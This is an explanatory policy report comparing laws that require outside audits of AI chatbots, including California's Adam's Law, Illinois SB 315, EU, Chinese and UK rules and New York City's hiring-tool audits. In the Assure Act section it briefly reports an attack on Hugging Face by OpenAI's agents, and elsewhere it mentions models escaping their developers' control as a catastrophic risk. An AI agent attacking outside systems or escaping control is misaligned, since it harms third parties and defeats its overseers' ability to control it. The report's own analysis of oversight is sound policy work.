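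Filmgoers seem to make the same mistake. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (2012) studied 1,303 widely released films, some of which distributors had withheld from critics before release. Withholding a film was associated with 10 to 30% higher American box-office revenue, and audiences were often disappointed.

In the app example, suppose half the parents ignore silence and assume a score of 50, while the other half reason correctly. If the price reflects the average of their estimates, the threshold rises from 40 to 60. The silent apps are then worth 30 on average but sell for 40. Parents may also have little chance to learn from experience, since they rarely hear when an app fails someone else's child.

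Several other assumptions fail for real chatbots. An operator may not know its own score, because its crisis classifier keeps no record of the cries for help it misses. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence can persist when outsiders can't tell whether a company is hiding bad news or has no news. There is also no single score to reveal, since an app might handle suicidal messages well and protect private data badly.

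Users also put little pressure on operators to say whether they accept audits. Many pay nothing, few will look for an audit policy, and a teenager may choose an app because her friends use it. Even an interested parent would learn less from an audit policy than from an audit, because an operator that agrees to future audits hasn't yet proved anything about its product. An operator's silence therefore doesn't mean its chatbot is one of the worst, and there is no good reason to expect competition to end that silence.

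### When attorneys general asked

On 9 December 2025 the attorneys general of 42 American states and territories wrote to 13 companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. The recipients included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Anthropic, and the makers of companion apps such as Character.AI and Replika. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *40 state AGs warn against delusional LLM outputs* (2025) lists independent third-party audits among the changes the attorneys general requested.

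The news site Storyboard18 reports that the attorneys general asked in their letter for auditors, who could be academics or civil society groups, to test systems before release. They also asked that the auditors be free to publish without the company's prior approval, a freedom METR didn't have at Anthropic even in October 2026. These requests cover much of what an audit pathway needs, but the letter was not a legal order.

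The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) says the companies had until 16 January 2026 to commit to changes. The announcement mentions safety testing, recalls and warnings to users, but not audits, so a company could have responded to its main points without addressing audits.

The first public responses didn't address audits either. *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company was reviewing the attorneys general's letter, shared their concerns and was improving ChatGPT's training. Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character.AI's maker hadn't replied by publication. These early comments to a reporter are weak evidence of what the companies eventually decided. The companies may have answered the attorneys general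 privately, but none appears to have published a reply to the request for audits.

### The audit clauses that disappeared

The July version of SB 243 came close to requiring the audit the invented app needs. It required operators to refer users who mentioned suicide to crisis services, undergo regular independent audits of their compliance with the bill, and publish a summary of the results. The committee argued in its analysis that the bill should cover general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps sold as companions.

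TechNet, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Civil Justice Association of California registered their opposition with the committee. No AI company did so under its own name. A company could therefore benefit from a campaign against audits without stating its own position on them.

*Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) cites state filings in which the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 in lobbying during the first half of 2025. CCIA reported $60,000. These sums covered many bills, so they don't show how much anyone spent on the audit clause.

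Amendments on 4 September removed the audits from the California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) and replaced them with self-reporting. Operators would report each year how many crisis referrals they had issued and describe their procedures for handling suicidal messages. This is a poor substitute for an audit, because the number of referrals doesn't show how many suicidal users the app missed.

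Three days later Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, withdrew its support. Haworth (2025), in *SB 243 Remove Support*, gives the loss of the audits as one of four reasons. Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics also withdrew their support. The paediatricians warned that without audits and other protections the bill could become "an empty gesture". CalMatters (2025) reports that CCIA, by contrast, came to support the bill. TechNet still had concerns.

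It isn't clear who asked for the audit clause to be removed. TechNet's coalition had objected to it, but the amendments also changed several other provisions that industry disliked. Two people briefed on the matter told Lima-Strong that Governor Gavin Newsom's office had been consulted about the amendments. The bill's author, Steve Padilla, defended the compromise, arguing that a bill can't protect anyone without enough votes and the governor's signature. Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025, and California returned to the subject in 2026 with Adam's Law.

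New York's RAISE Act lost its audit clause before lawmakers passed it in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original bill required large developers to hire outside auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general. The passed version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), required only an annual review by the developer itself. An audit under the act would probably not have covered crisis referrals anyway, because the act deals with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

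The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that amendments signed in March 2026 dropped the audit clause, but the text the legislature passed nine months earlier no longer contained it. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the act after it passed, so those negotiations can't explain the clause's removal.

RAISE had powerful opponents, but their known objections concern the bill as a whole. The American Prospect names the venture capitalist Ron Conway as an opponent and says that Tech:NYC, an industry association, wanted changes. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes "ferocious opposition" from technology lobbyists and venture capitalists. Neither account shows who got the audit clause removed. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored RAISE, introduced the May 2026 bill to restore outside verification.

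### OpenAI's support for compulsory audits

OpenAI's 2026 policy statements are more favourable to audits than its terms for ChatGPT suggest. In its June agenda, OpenAI says that accountability mechanisms for teenagers' safety, "including independent audits", are essential. It also wants governments to be able to check whether companies are carrying out their safeguards. This is a clear position on consumer products, but it concerns what the law should require. It doesn't invite anyone to audit ChatGPT or tell researchers where to apply.

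The agenda also supports three state laws or bills on advanced AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The first two don't require audits, so supporting them doesn't amount to supporting compulsory audits.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI asked Congress in September for compulsory testing and independent assessment. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the audit requirement in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill covering the largest AI companies, on 15 September. This was the first time OpenAI had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

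A company can sincerely support compulsory audits without volunteering for one. In the example of the apps, an operator that volunteers pays 20 while its silent rivals pay nothing, but a law would make the rivals pay too. A large company may also find national rules simpler than a different set in each state. In its agenda, OpenAI says a comprehensive federal framework should override state laws on the same risks from advanced models.

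OpenAI has also shown that it can publish terms for outside access. Its *Strengthening safety with external testing* discusses the confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers. In November the company began a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says they will examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The published rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI could publish a similar page for ChatGPT, stating whether researchers may register test accounts as teenagers and whom to contact before they start.

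### What users can conclude from silence

An operator that says nothing about audits hasn't refused one. A researcher who asks the invented app's operator might well get permission, and the app might be very good at referring users to crisis help. But until the operator answers, neither the researcher nor a parent has a commitment to rely on.

The best way to learn more is to ask a company a precise question in writing, such as whether an independent auditor may test the app's crisis referrals and publish the result. A refusal would answer the question for now. Even no reply would be more informative than a gap in the terms, because the company would have had a chance to consider the question. For the same reason, the lack of public answers to the attorneys general is stronger evidence of reluctance than any omission from the companies' terms, though private replies could change that judgement.

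## Which laws now require an outside audit?

Very few laws require outside audits of consumer chatbots. The clearest example is California's Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, but its first audits aren't due until January 2029. Illinois requires annual audits of the largest AI developers, but only for catastrophic risks. The European Union, China and the United Kingdom mostly rely on the makers of ordinary chatbots to assess their own products, though regulators can investigate.

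### Who needs an audit under Adam's Law

Adam's Law (SB 1119) applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in California. It defines companion chatbots by what they can do, whatever their makers call them. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) therefore expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and voice assistants, and chatbots that colleges or employers offer only for teaching or work.

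Most of the duties, including the audit, apply only to operators that let under-18s use their chatbots. An operator can avoid the audit by determining its users' ages and keeping minors out. That could exempt Claude, which Anthropic limits to adults, but an age limit in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. Operators have to use an age signal from the user's device or app store or, if that is inconclusive, reasonably determine that the user isn't a minor. Eichen and Leong report that the state's proposed rules for determining age reject self-declared ages.

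Another exemption, which probably matters more, applies until 1 January 2032 to any operator that had less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earn far more. Most makers of specialist companion apps and talking toys probably earn less, so the toy makers would be exempt even if their toys count as companion chatbots. The operator of the invented app could be exempt from the audit for five years, although the law's other protections for children would still apply.

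The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records the American Innovators Network's objection that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups. But a small operator may also have the fewest staff working on safety, and low revenue doesn't make an app safer for a distressed teenager. The exemption for low-revenue operators also refers only to the operator's revenue, not its affiliates', so a large company might try to qualify by running its chatbot through a subsidiary.

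An operator whose chatbot is already available needs its first audit by 1 January 2029, when a 15-year-old who uses the invented app today will be 17 or 18. An operator that launches its first chatbot after that date needs the audit before launch. Further audits follow every two years, and one audit can cover several comparable chatbots.

The operator also needs an audit before it releases a substantial modification, meaning an update that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. This applies only if the operator's own risk assessment shows that the update increases the risk to children, so the operator decides, at least initially, whether an update triggers an audit. If an update made the invented app worse and the operator's assessment missed it, no auditor would have to examine the app for up to two years.

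### Two versions of the audit rules

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, so summaries can easily describe the wrong one. Lawmakers passed it alongside AB 1405, a law for registering AI auditors, and wrote one version in case AB 1405 failed and the other in case it took effect by 1 January 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill became law on 9 September. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so the version written for AB 1405 taking effect should apply.

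The unused version has stricter rules on independence. It bars an operator from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making payment depend on the results. It also requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The version that should apply has none of these rules, but the official digest at the top of the act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), still describes the perjury requirement.

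AB 1405 fills much of the gap by forbidding conflicts of interest and requiring a signed statement from the auditor, though it doesn't mention perjury. (According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the governor's office says AB 1405 and SB 813, another new law, set the nation's first standards for independent AI audits.) But AB 1405's rules bind registered auditors, and the state won't start issuing registration numbers until 1 January 2029, the same day by which operators of existing chatbots must finish their first audits. For most of the first round, the only safeguard may be that Adam's Law requires an "independent third-party auditor", a phrase it doesn't define.

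### What the auditor has to decide

The auditor must judge whether the operator set up suitable policies for meeting the law's requirements and followed them. The audit report must describe those policies, the measures against harm to children and how they were tested, any material deviations, and the operator's internal controls. It must also assess whether the operator has put senior staff in charge of those controls and given them real authority.

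The requirements directly cover the invented app's claim about crisis referrals. From 1 July 2027, an operator that admits children must have a crisis protocol that gives a child timely support within the app and a clear referral to a crisis service. If the operator concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of self-harm or suicide, it must alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or offer a quick way to reach a helpline. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things to children, including encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest and helping them hide their use from parents.

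By default, the app must also turn off memory between conversations for a fifteen-year-old and limit her to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. An auditor would therefore need to know how well the crisis protocol works both under the default settings and after a parent has turned memory back on.

The law sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements, such as how quickly a "timely" referral must come or what share of suicidal messages an app may miss. An auditor could therefore issue a clean report on an operator that wrote a sensible protocol, trained its staff and followed the protocol every day, even if its classifier missed one in twenty suicidal messages.

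### Documents, but no right to test

Under Adam's Law, the operator must give the auditor "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit and keep it while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward. The law does not give the auditor a right to test the chatbot, set up accounts, interview staff or read users' conversations. The report must document how the safeguards were tested, but the operator may do that testing itself. The law therefore does not guarantee the API tests and interviews with key staff that are part of even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance.

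An auditor could argue that "documentation" includes conversations. The law offers some support for this, because it lets operators restrict access to protect "individual privacy", which would make little sense if auditors never saw personal information. The marked-up drafts in CalMatters (2026) show that lawmakers added those words late in the process. The law also requires operators to preserve certain conversations for at least three years, such as when they know a child has seriously self-harmed because of the chatbot. But an operator could reply that documentation means papers about a system, not the private messages that pass through it, and a court might have to decide.

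Even if the auditor won that argument, the preserved conversations would be a poor sample. They come from cases the operator already knows about, so they leave out the children whose messages its classifier missed.

Adam's Law doesn't forbid testing, and an operator confident in its product may well agree to it. If the operator refuses, the auditor could open an ordinary account and pose as a child, but that would break terms of service like OpenAI's. The law has no safe harbour for auditors or anyone else who does this.

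To protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, privacy or public safety, the operator may also limit note-taking and copying, require the auditor to read everything on its premises, and impose confidentiality. These precautions are sensible for a teenager's messages about suicide but much harder to justify for test results. If the invented app's operator showed the auditor referral rates from forty internal tests and forbade notes, the auditor couldn't easily recalculate the rates, compare them with documents seen a week later or ask a colleague to check them.

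This is also hard to reconcile with AB 1405, which requires registered auditors to keep the documentation that supports their results for at least ten years. Auditors must also report any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, but that report goes to the operator, and the operator's summary for the state doesn't have to mention the gaps.

### Who sees the report

The operator, and not the auditor, sends the results to the state and the public:

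1. Within 30 business days of receiving the report, the operator sends the Attorney General a summary of the findings. A responsible officer attests that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury.
2. Within 90 days, the operator posts a high-level summary on its website.
3. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause". The operator then has 30 business days to supply it and may make reasonable redactions to protect trade secrets and privacy, provided it explains them.

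The full report stays confidential, although the Attorney General can use it to enforce the law.

Under Adam's Law, the Attorney General needs cause to obtain an audit report, but the law doesn't define "for cause", and the best evidence of a problem may be in the report itself. Outside complaints could help establish cause. By 1 January 2028 the Attorney General must set up a public system for complaints about companion chatbots, and operators that admit children must let third parties report incidents to them directly. A group such as CCDH could test a chatbot, send its results through both channels and ask the Attorney General to obtain the audit report. These channels partly meet one requirement of an audit pathway, that someone has to receive the result, but the law doesn't require the Attorney General or the operator to act on it.

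Public prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If an operator negligently skipped its audit and a court counted 10,000 children as affected, the maximum would be $50 million. It is unclear whether a court would count them, since a missing audit may not affect any particular child. Families can't sue over a missing audit. They can sue only if a child suffers harm because the operator broke certain safety requirements, such as the one for a crisis protocol.

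### How the audit clause shrank

Earlier drafts would have made the audits more frequent and much more public. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the March version, and the Assembly committee's analysis shows that the main audit provisions were still in the bill on 25 June. The marked-up text in CalMatters shows an intermediate draft and the final cuts.

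| | March to June drafts | Intermediate draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Every two years, starting by July 2027 | Every two years, starting by January 2029 |
| What the Attorney General receives | The audit report | The audit report, directly from the auditor | The operator's summary, and the report only for cause |
| What the public sees | A yearly state report summarising each audit | The audit report, with redactions | The operator's high-level summary |
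| What researchers can get | Anonymised, aggregated audit data | Anonymised, aggregated audit data | Nothing beyond the public summary |

The audit also became easier to pass. In the intermediate draft, the auditor had to report whether the operator had "substantially complied" with the law. The final version instead covers policies and practices, and a company can follow a policy that doesn't work. The early drafts also required operators to use "empirical data from actual use" in their risk assessments. That could have revealed the share of real crisis conversations in which an app fails, which is the figure outsiders most need. The final law requires only a summary of the operator's evaluations.

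Cost may explain some of the cuts. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) warned in May that the Attorney General would face significant one-time costs for writing audit regulations and major annual costs for the yearly public report. But letting operators post the auditors' own reports would have cost the state very little. The law's stated reason for secrecy is to protect companies' proprietary information, but redactions could have protected it. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill at its April hearing, though none of these documents shows who asked for which change.

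Some descriptions of the law are out of date. GovBuddy's summary, marked as verified on 15 September, still includes a yearly public report from the Attorney General, although the final text on the same page has none. Unlike SB 243, Adam's Law will require the largest operators to pay an outsider to read their documents and reach a conclusion, and an auditor who finds a bad result there will be hard to ignore.

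### Illinois audits for catastrophes

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, was signed on 6 July 2026. It requires more frequent and more public audits than Adam's Law does, but for a different kind of harm. It applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law does not cover an app that runs on a smaller model, however many people use it.

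From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each of these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, which include publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

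The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A model's failure to refer suicidal teenagers to a helpline wouldn't qualify, even if that failure contributed to a hundred separate deaths.

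The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the company has to publish. "Materials" is broader than "documentation", the word used in Adam's Law, and could more easily cover logs or access to a model, but this law doesn't expressly grant a right to run tests either. Developers can impose the same kinds of restrictions on notes, copies and removal as in California.

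The public will be able to read much of an Illinois audit about the risk of engineered pandemics, but only the operator's summary of a California audit of a chatbot used by children. Within 30 days of receiving the Illinois report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer may redact the report where necessary but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

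### Proposals in the United States

Congress hasn't yet required outside audits of consumer chatbots. Pending proposals include the SAFE KIDS Act, a draft called the Great American AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act, whose audit requirement OpenAI has endorsed. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

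For consumer products, the clauses on state laws may matter as much as the audit requirements. If Congress overrode state rules on chatbots without adding an equivalent, it could eliminate the audits required by Adam's Law before the first one was due. Illinois's law lets developers follow a federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

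California may also adopt stricter rules for advanced models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes a bill, AB 1, that she introduced on 7 December. Under the bill, the state would assign evaluators to work inside companies that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for frontier AI. This would avoid a weakness of Adam's Law, which lets the operator choose and pay its own auditor. Companies would also have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them.

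Bauer-Kahan presents the Assure Act partly as a response to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because it is unclear whether existing law required anyone to report the attack. The act would require a report on such incidents within 24 hours. It would also extend California's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). But its evaluators would look for catastrophic risks, so the act would not require anyone to check the invented app's crisis referrals.

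### The European Union's AI Act

An ordinary consumer chatbot isn't normally in the high-risk category of the EU's AI Act. Under Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, its provider must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. Since February 2025 the act has also banned AI that manipulates people, or exploits weaknesses such as those linked to age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. A companion app that frightened a lonely child into staying online might break that ban. But the act doesn't require an outsider to check whether the app complies with the ban, before or after its release.

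Some high-risk systems need an outside assessment by a "notified body", an organisation that a national government has approved to check products against EU law. Most providers can still assess their own systems, including those that help to select job applicants, mark exams or judge creditworthiness. Notified bodies mainly deal with biometric systems whose makers haven't fully applied recognised standards, and with AI in products that already need outside checks, such as many medical devices. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression could fall into the second group, but the invented app wouldn't become a medical device just by giving out a helpline number.

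The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. These are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires annual outside audits, but only of very large online platforms and search engines.

Separate rules cover the models underneath chatbots. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have to test for "systemic" risks and reduce them. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies a recognised way to show compliance. Many have signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused.

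The code commits signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. After release, the company must also give some outside evaluators free access to the model. It may not take legal or technical action against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided they follow conditions such as leaving users' data alone. This protection is one of the few safe harbours that major AI companies have promised a regulator they will honour.

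The protection covers only people who study systemic risks in models. The code lists four: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. Manipulation comes closest to consumer harm, but the code addresses it on a large scale. A researcher who poses as a suicidal teenager in the hypothetical app couldn't safely rely on this protection, particularly if the app's operator only rents its model and never signed the code.

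The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. If the same company makes both the model and the chatbot, the office can also supervise the chatbot's compliance with the Act. It could therefore investigate ChatGPT, but it decides when to act, and a parent or researcher can't order an evaluation.

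### China's security assessments

China checks public chatbots before release more systematically than California or the EU. Under rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, these rules cover most general chatbots. The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. Officials then review the results and test the service.

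A Chinese technical standard from February 2024, later the basis for a national standard, sets numerical thresholds for the assessment. The assessor draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it isn't supposed to answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. These thresholds make the assessment much easier to repeat and compare than one under Adam's Law, which sets none.

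But many of the questions test whether a service censors political content. The standard's 31 listed risks include undermining state power and violating "core socialist values", alongside discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and breaches of privacy. The pass mark is also far too low to support a safety claim like the invented app's, since a service could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass.

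Officials can later inspect a service and require its provider to explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms. The provider must also give officials the technical and data support they need. This is deeper access than Adam's Law guarantees, but users and independent researchers get no comparable right, and the full assessments aren't routinely published.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator also proposed rules aimed at companion products. Under the draft, which covers human-like AI services, a provider would need a security assessment on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A staff member would have to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raised suicide. An assessor could check that quite easily by raising suicide from a test account and seeing whether a person joins the conversation.

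### What British regulators can order

The United Kingdom doesn't require routine outside audits of chatbots, but its regulators can order an examination when they have concerns. The communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. In November 2024 it explained that the act covers a chatbot if, for example, it searches several websites or lets users share its output with each other on the service. A private one-to-one companion chatbot could fall outside these categories. In February 2026 the government announced plans to bring all AI chatbots under the act's rules on illegal content.

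Where the act applies, Ofcom has most of the powers that an auditor of the invented app would want. It can demand documents, interview staff, enter premises to carry out an audit, and require the company to run a test while officials watch remotely. It can also appoint a "skilled person" to write a report, which the company has to pay for. Ofcom could ask this expert to find out how often the invented app fails to refer suicidal teenagers to help, and the company couldn't limit the expert to reading documents. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater.

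The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), can order compulsory inspections of how a company handles personal information. It has examined one consumer chatbot, Snapchat's My AI. In October 2023 it provisionally found that Snap hadn't properly assessed the privacy risks to children and other users. In response, Snap carried out a more thorough assessment, and the ICO closed the case in May 2024. The ICO did not audit what My AI said to children.

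British powers could produce a better audit than Adam's Law, because Ofcom can match its demands to the suspected problem. But they are less predictable. A Californian operator above the revenue threshold faces an audit every two years, while a British operator may never face an examination if nothing draws Ofcom's attention.

### The rules side by side

The table covers rules already in force or enacted with a later start date, and leaves out the bills and drafts.

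| Rule | Who is examined | For what | With what access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam's Law, California (first audits due by January 2029) | Companion chatbot operators that admit children, with revenue of at least $500 million until 2032 | Policies and practices for children's safety | Necessary documentation, with no stated right to test or read conversations | Attorney General gets a summary, and the full report for cause; public gets a high-level summary |
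| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2028) | Developers of the largest models, with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with rules on catastrophic risk | Necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents | Public and state officials get a redacted report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Some biometric systems and AI in certain regulated products, but not ordinary chatbots | Conformity with the act before sale | Technical documentation, with further tests and access where necessary | The provider and the notified body, with authorities able to ask for documents |
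| EU general-purpose AI code (voluntary) | Signatories' most capable models | Systemic risks, such as weapons and cyberattacks | Enough access to the model to evaluate it | The company and the AI Office, with summaries published where necessary |
| China's generative AI rules (since August 2023) | Public services that could influence opinion, including most general chatbots | Political content, discrimination, privacy and other listed risks | Test questions and training data, with technical support for official inspections | The authorities |
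| UK Online Safety Act | Chatbots within the act's scope, when Ofcom decides to act | Suspected breaches and related risks | Documents, staff, premises and live tests | Ofcom, which may publish its findings |

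## How have compulsory audits of digital services worked?

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. In the United States, the FTC ordered Facebook and Google to undergo regular privacy assessments after accusing both of misleading users. These audits have led to some fixes and revealed information that companies would probably have kept private. But auditors often measured a company against its own definitions, and they missed or skipped some of the most serious problems.

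### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, who must not have a financial stake in the company or the outcome. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

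The required test is simple arithmetic. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants who advance. Dividing that by the rate of the most successful group gives the impact ratio. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women:

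- men's selection rate = 50/100 = 0.5
- women's selection rate = 40/100 = 0.4
- women's impact ratio = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8

For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median, grouping applicants by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

American regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The tool in the example just meets it. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 still complies with it, although other discrimination laws apply.

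Missing data can hide a bad result. Suppose another 20 people applied without stating their sex, and the tool rejected them all. An auditor who left them out would still report an impact ratio of 0.8. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40/120, or 0.33, and their impact ratio would be 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that the audited tools could often violate the four-fifths rule when missing data was taken into account.

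*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect, or whether to examine the tool alone or the whole hiring process. Most employers rent their tools, so they and their auditors usually can't inspect the software or its training data.

### How many employers posted an audit?

About five months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers would, for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers that had jobs open in the city when a student looked, Consumer Reports' *New Research* reports 14 audits and 12 notices. In both groups, about 5% of employers had posted an audit.

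The other 95% of employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use identical software, and one could avoid the audit by giving the score slightly less weight. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* says employers can properly consider themselves exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role. Outsiders can't see how much weight a manager gives a score, so they can't distinguish an employer that broke the law from one that was exempt or had no such tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

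The audits that employers did post may also overrepresent good results. Wright and colleagues found 13 different reports with 386 impact ratios, and 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. An employer with a low ratio has good reason not to publish it, because rejected applicants could use it in a lawsuit. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, up to a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost far more.

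Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over more than a year. By November 2024 they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry survey. The city kept no central collection, and some employers and auditors posted each year's audit at the same web address, overwriting the previous one.

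The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants who don't know that software screened them are unlikely to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, says the department had particular trouble when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit.

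Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city department that enforces the law agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations after criticism of how it took complaints and reviewed bias audits.

The law also changed some employers' behaviour without much enforcement. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes employers that stopped using the tools. This may have spared some applicants a biased algorithm, but it may also have left the decision to biased managers, whom nobody has to audit.

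### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly independent audit of every online platform or search engine that the European Commission has designated as "very large" (more than 45 million monthly users in the EU). The act applies to services such as Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and Amazon. The company pays for the audit, as Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) notes, but the fee must not depend on the result. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that audits are required partly because people have often questioned whether platforms' own figures are reliable.

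The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data, including data about its algorithms. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and recommends fixes unless the opinion is fully positive. The company then publishes the report, with redactions where necessary, and its response to the recommendations. As written, these rules are much closer to what an auditor of the invented app needs than Adam's Law or Local Law 144.

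Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found that three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. These first audits were cautious. On the duty to assess and reduce risks to society, auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process, and seldom judged whether it had identified the right risks or done enough about them.

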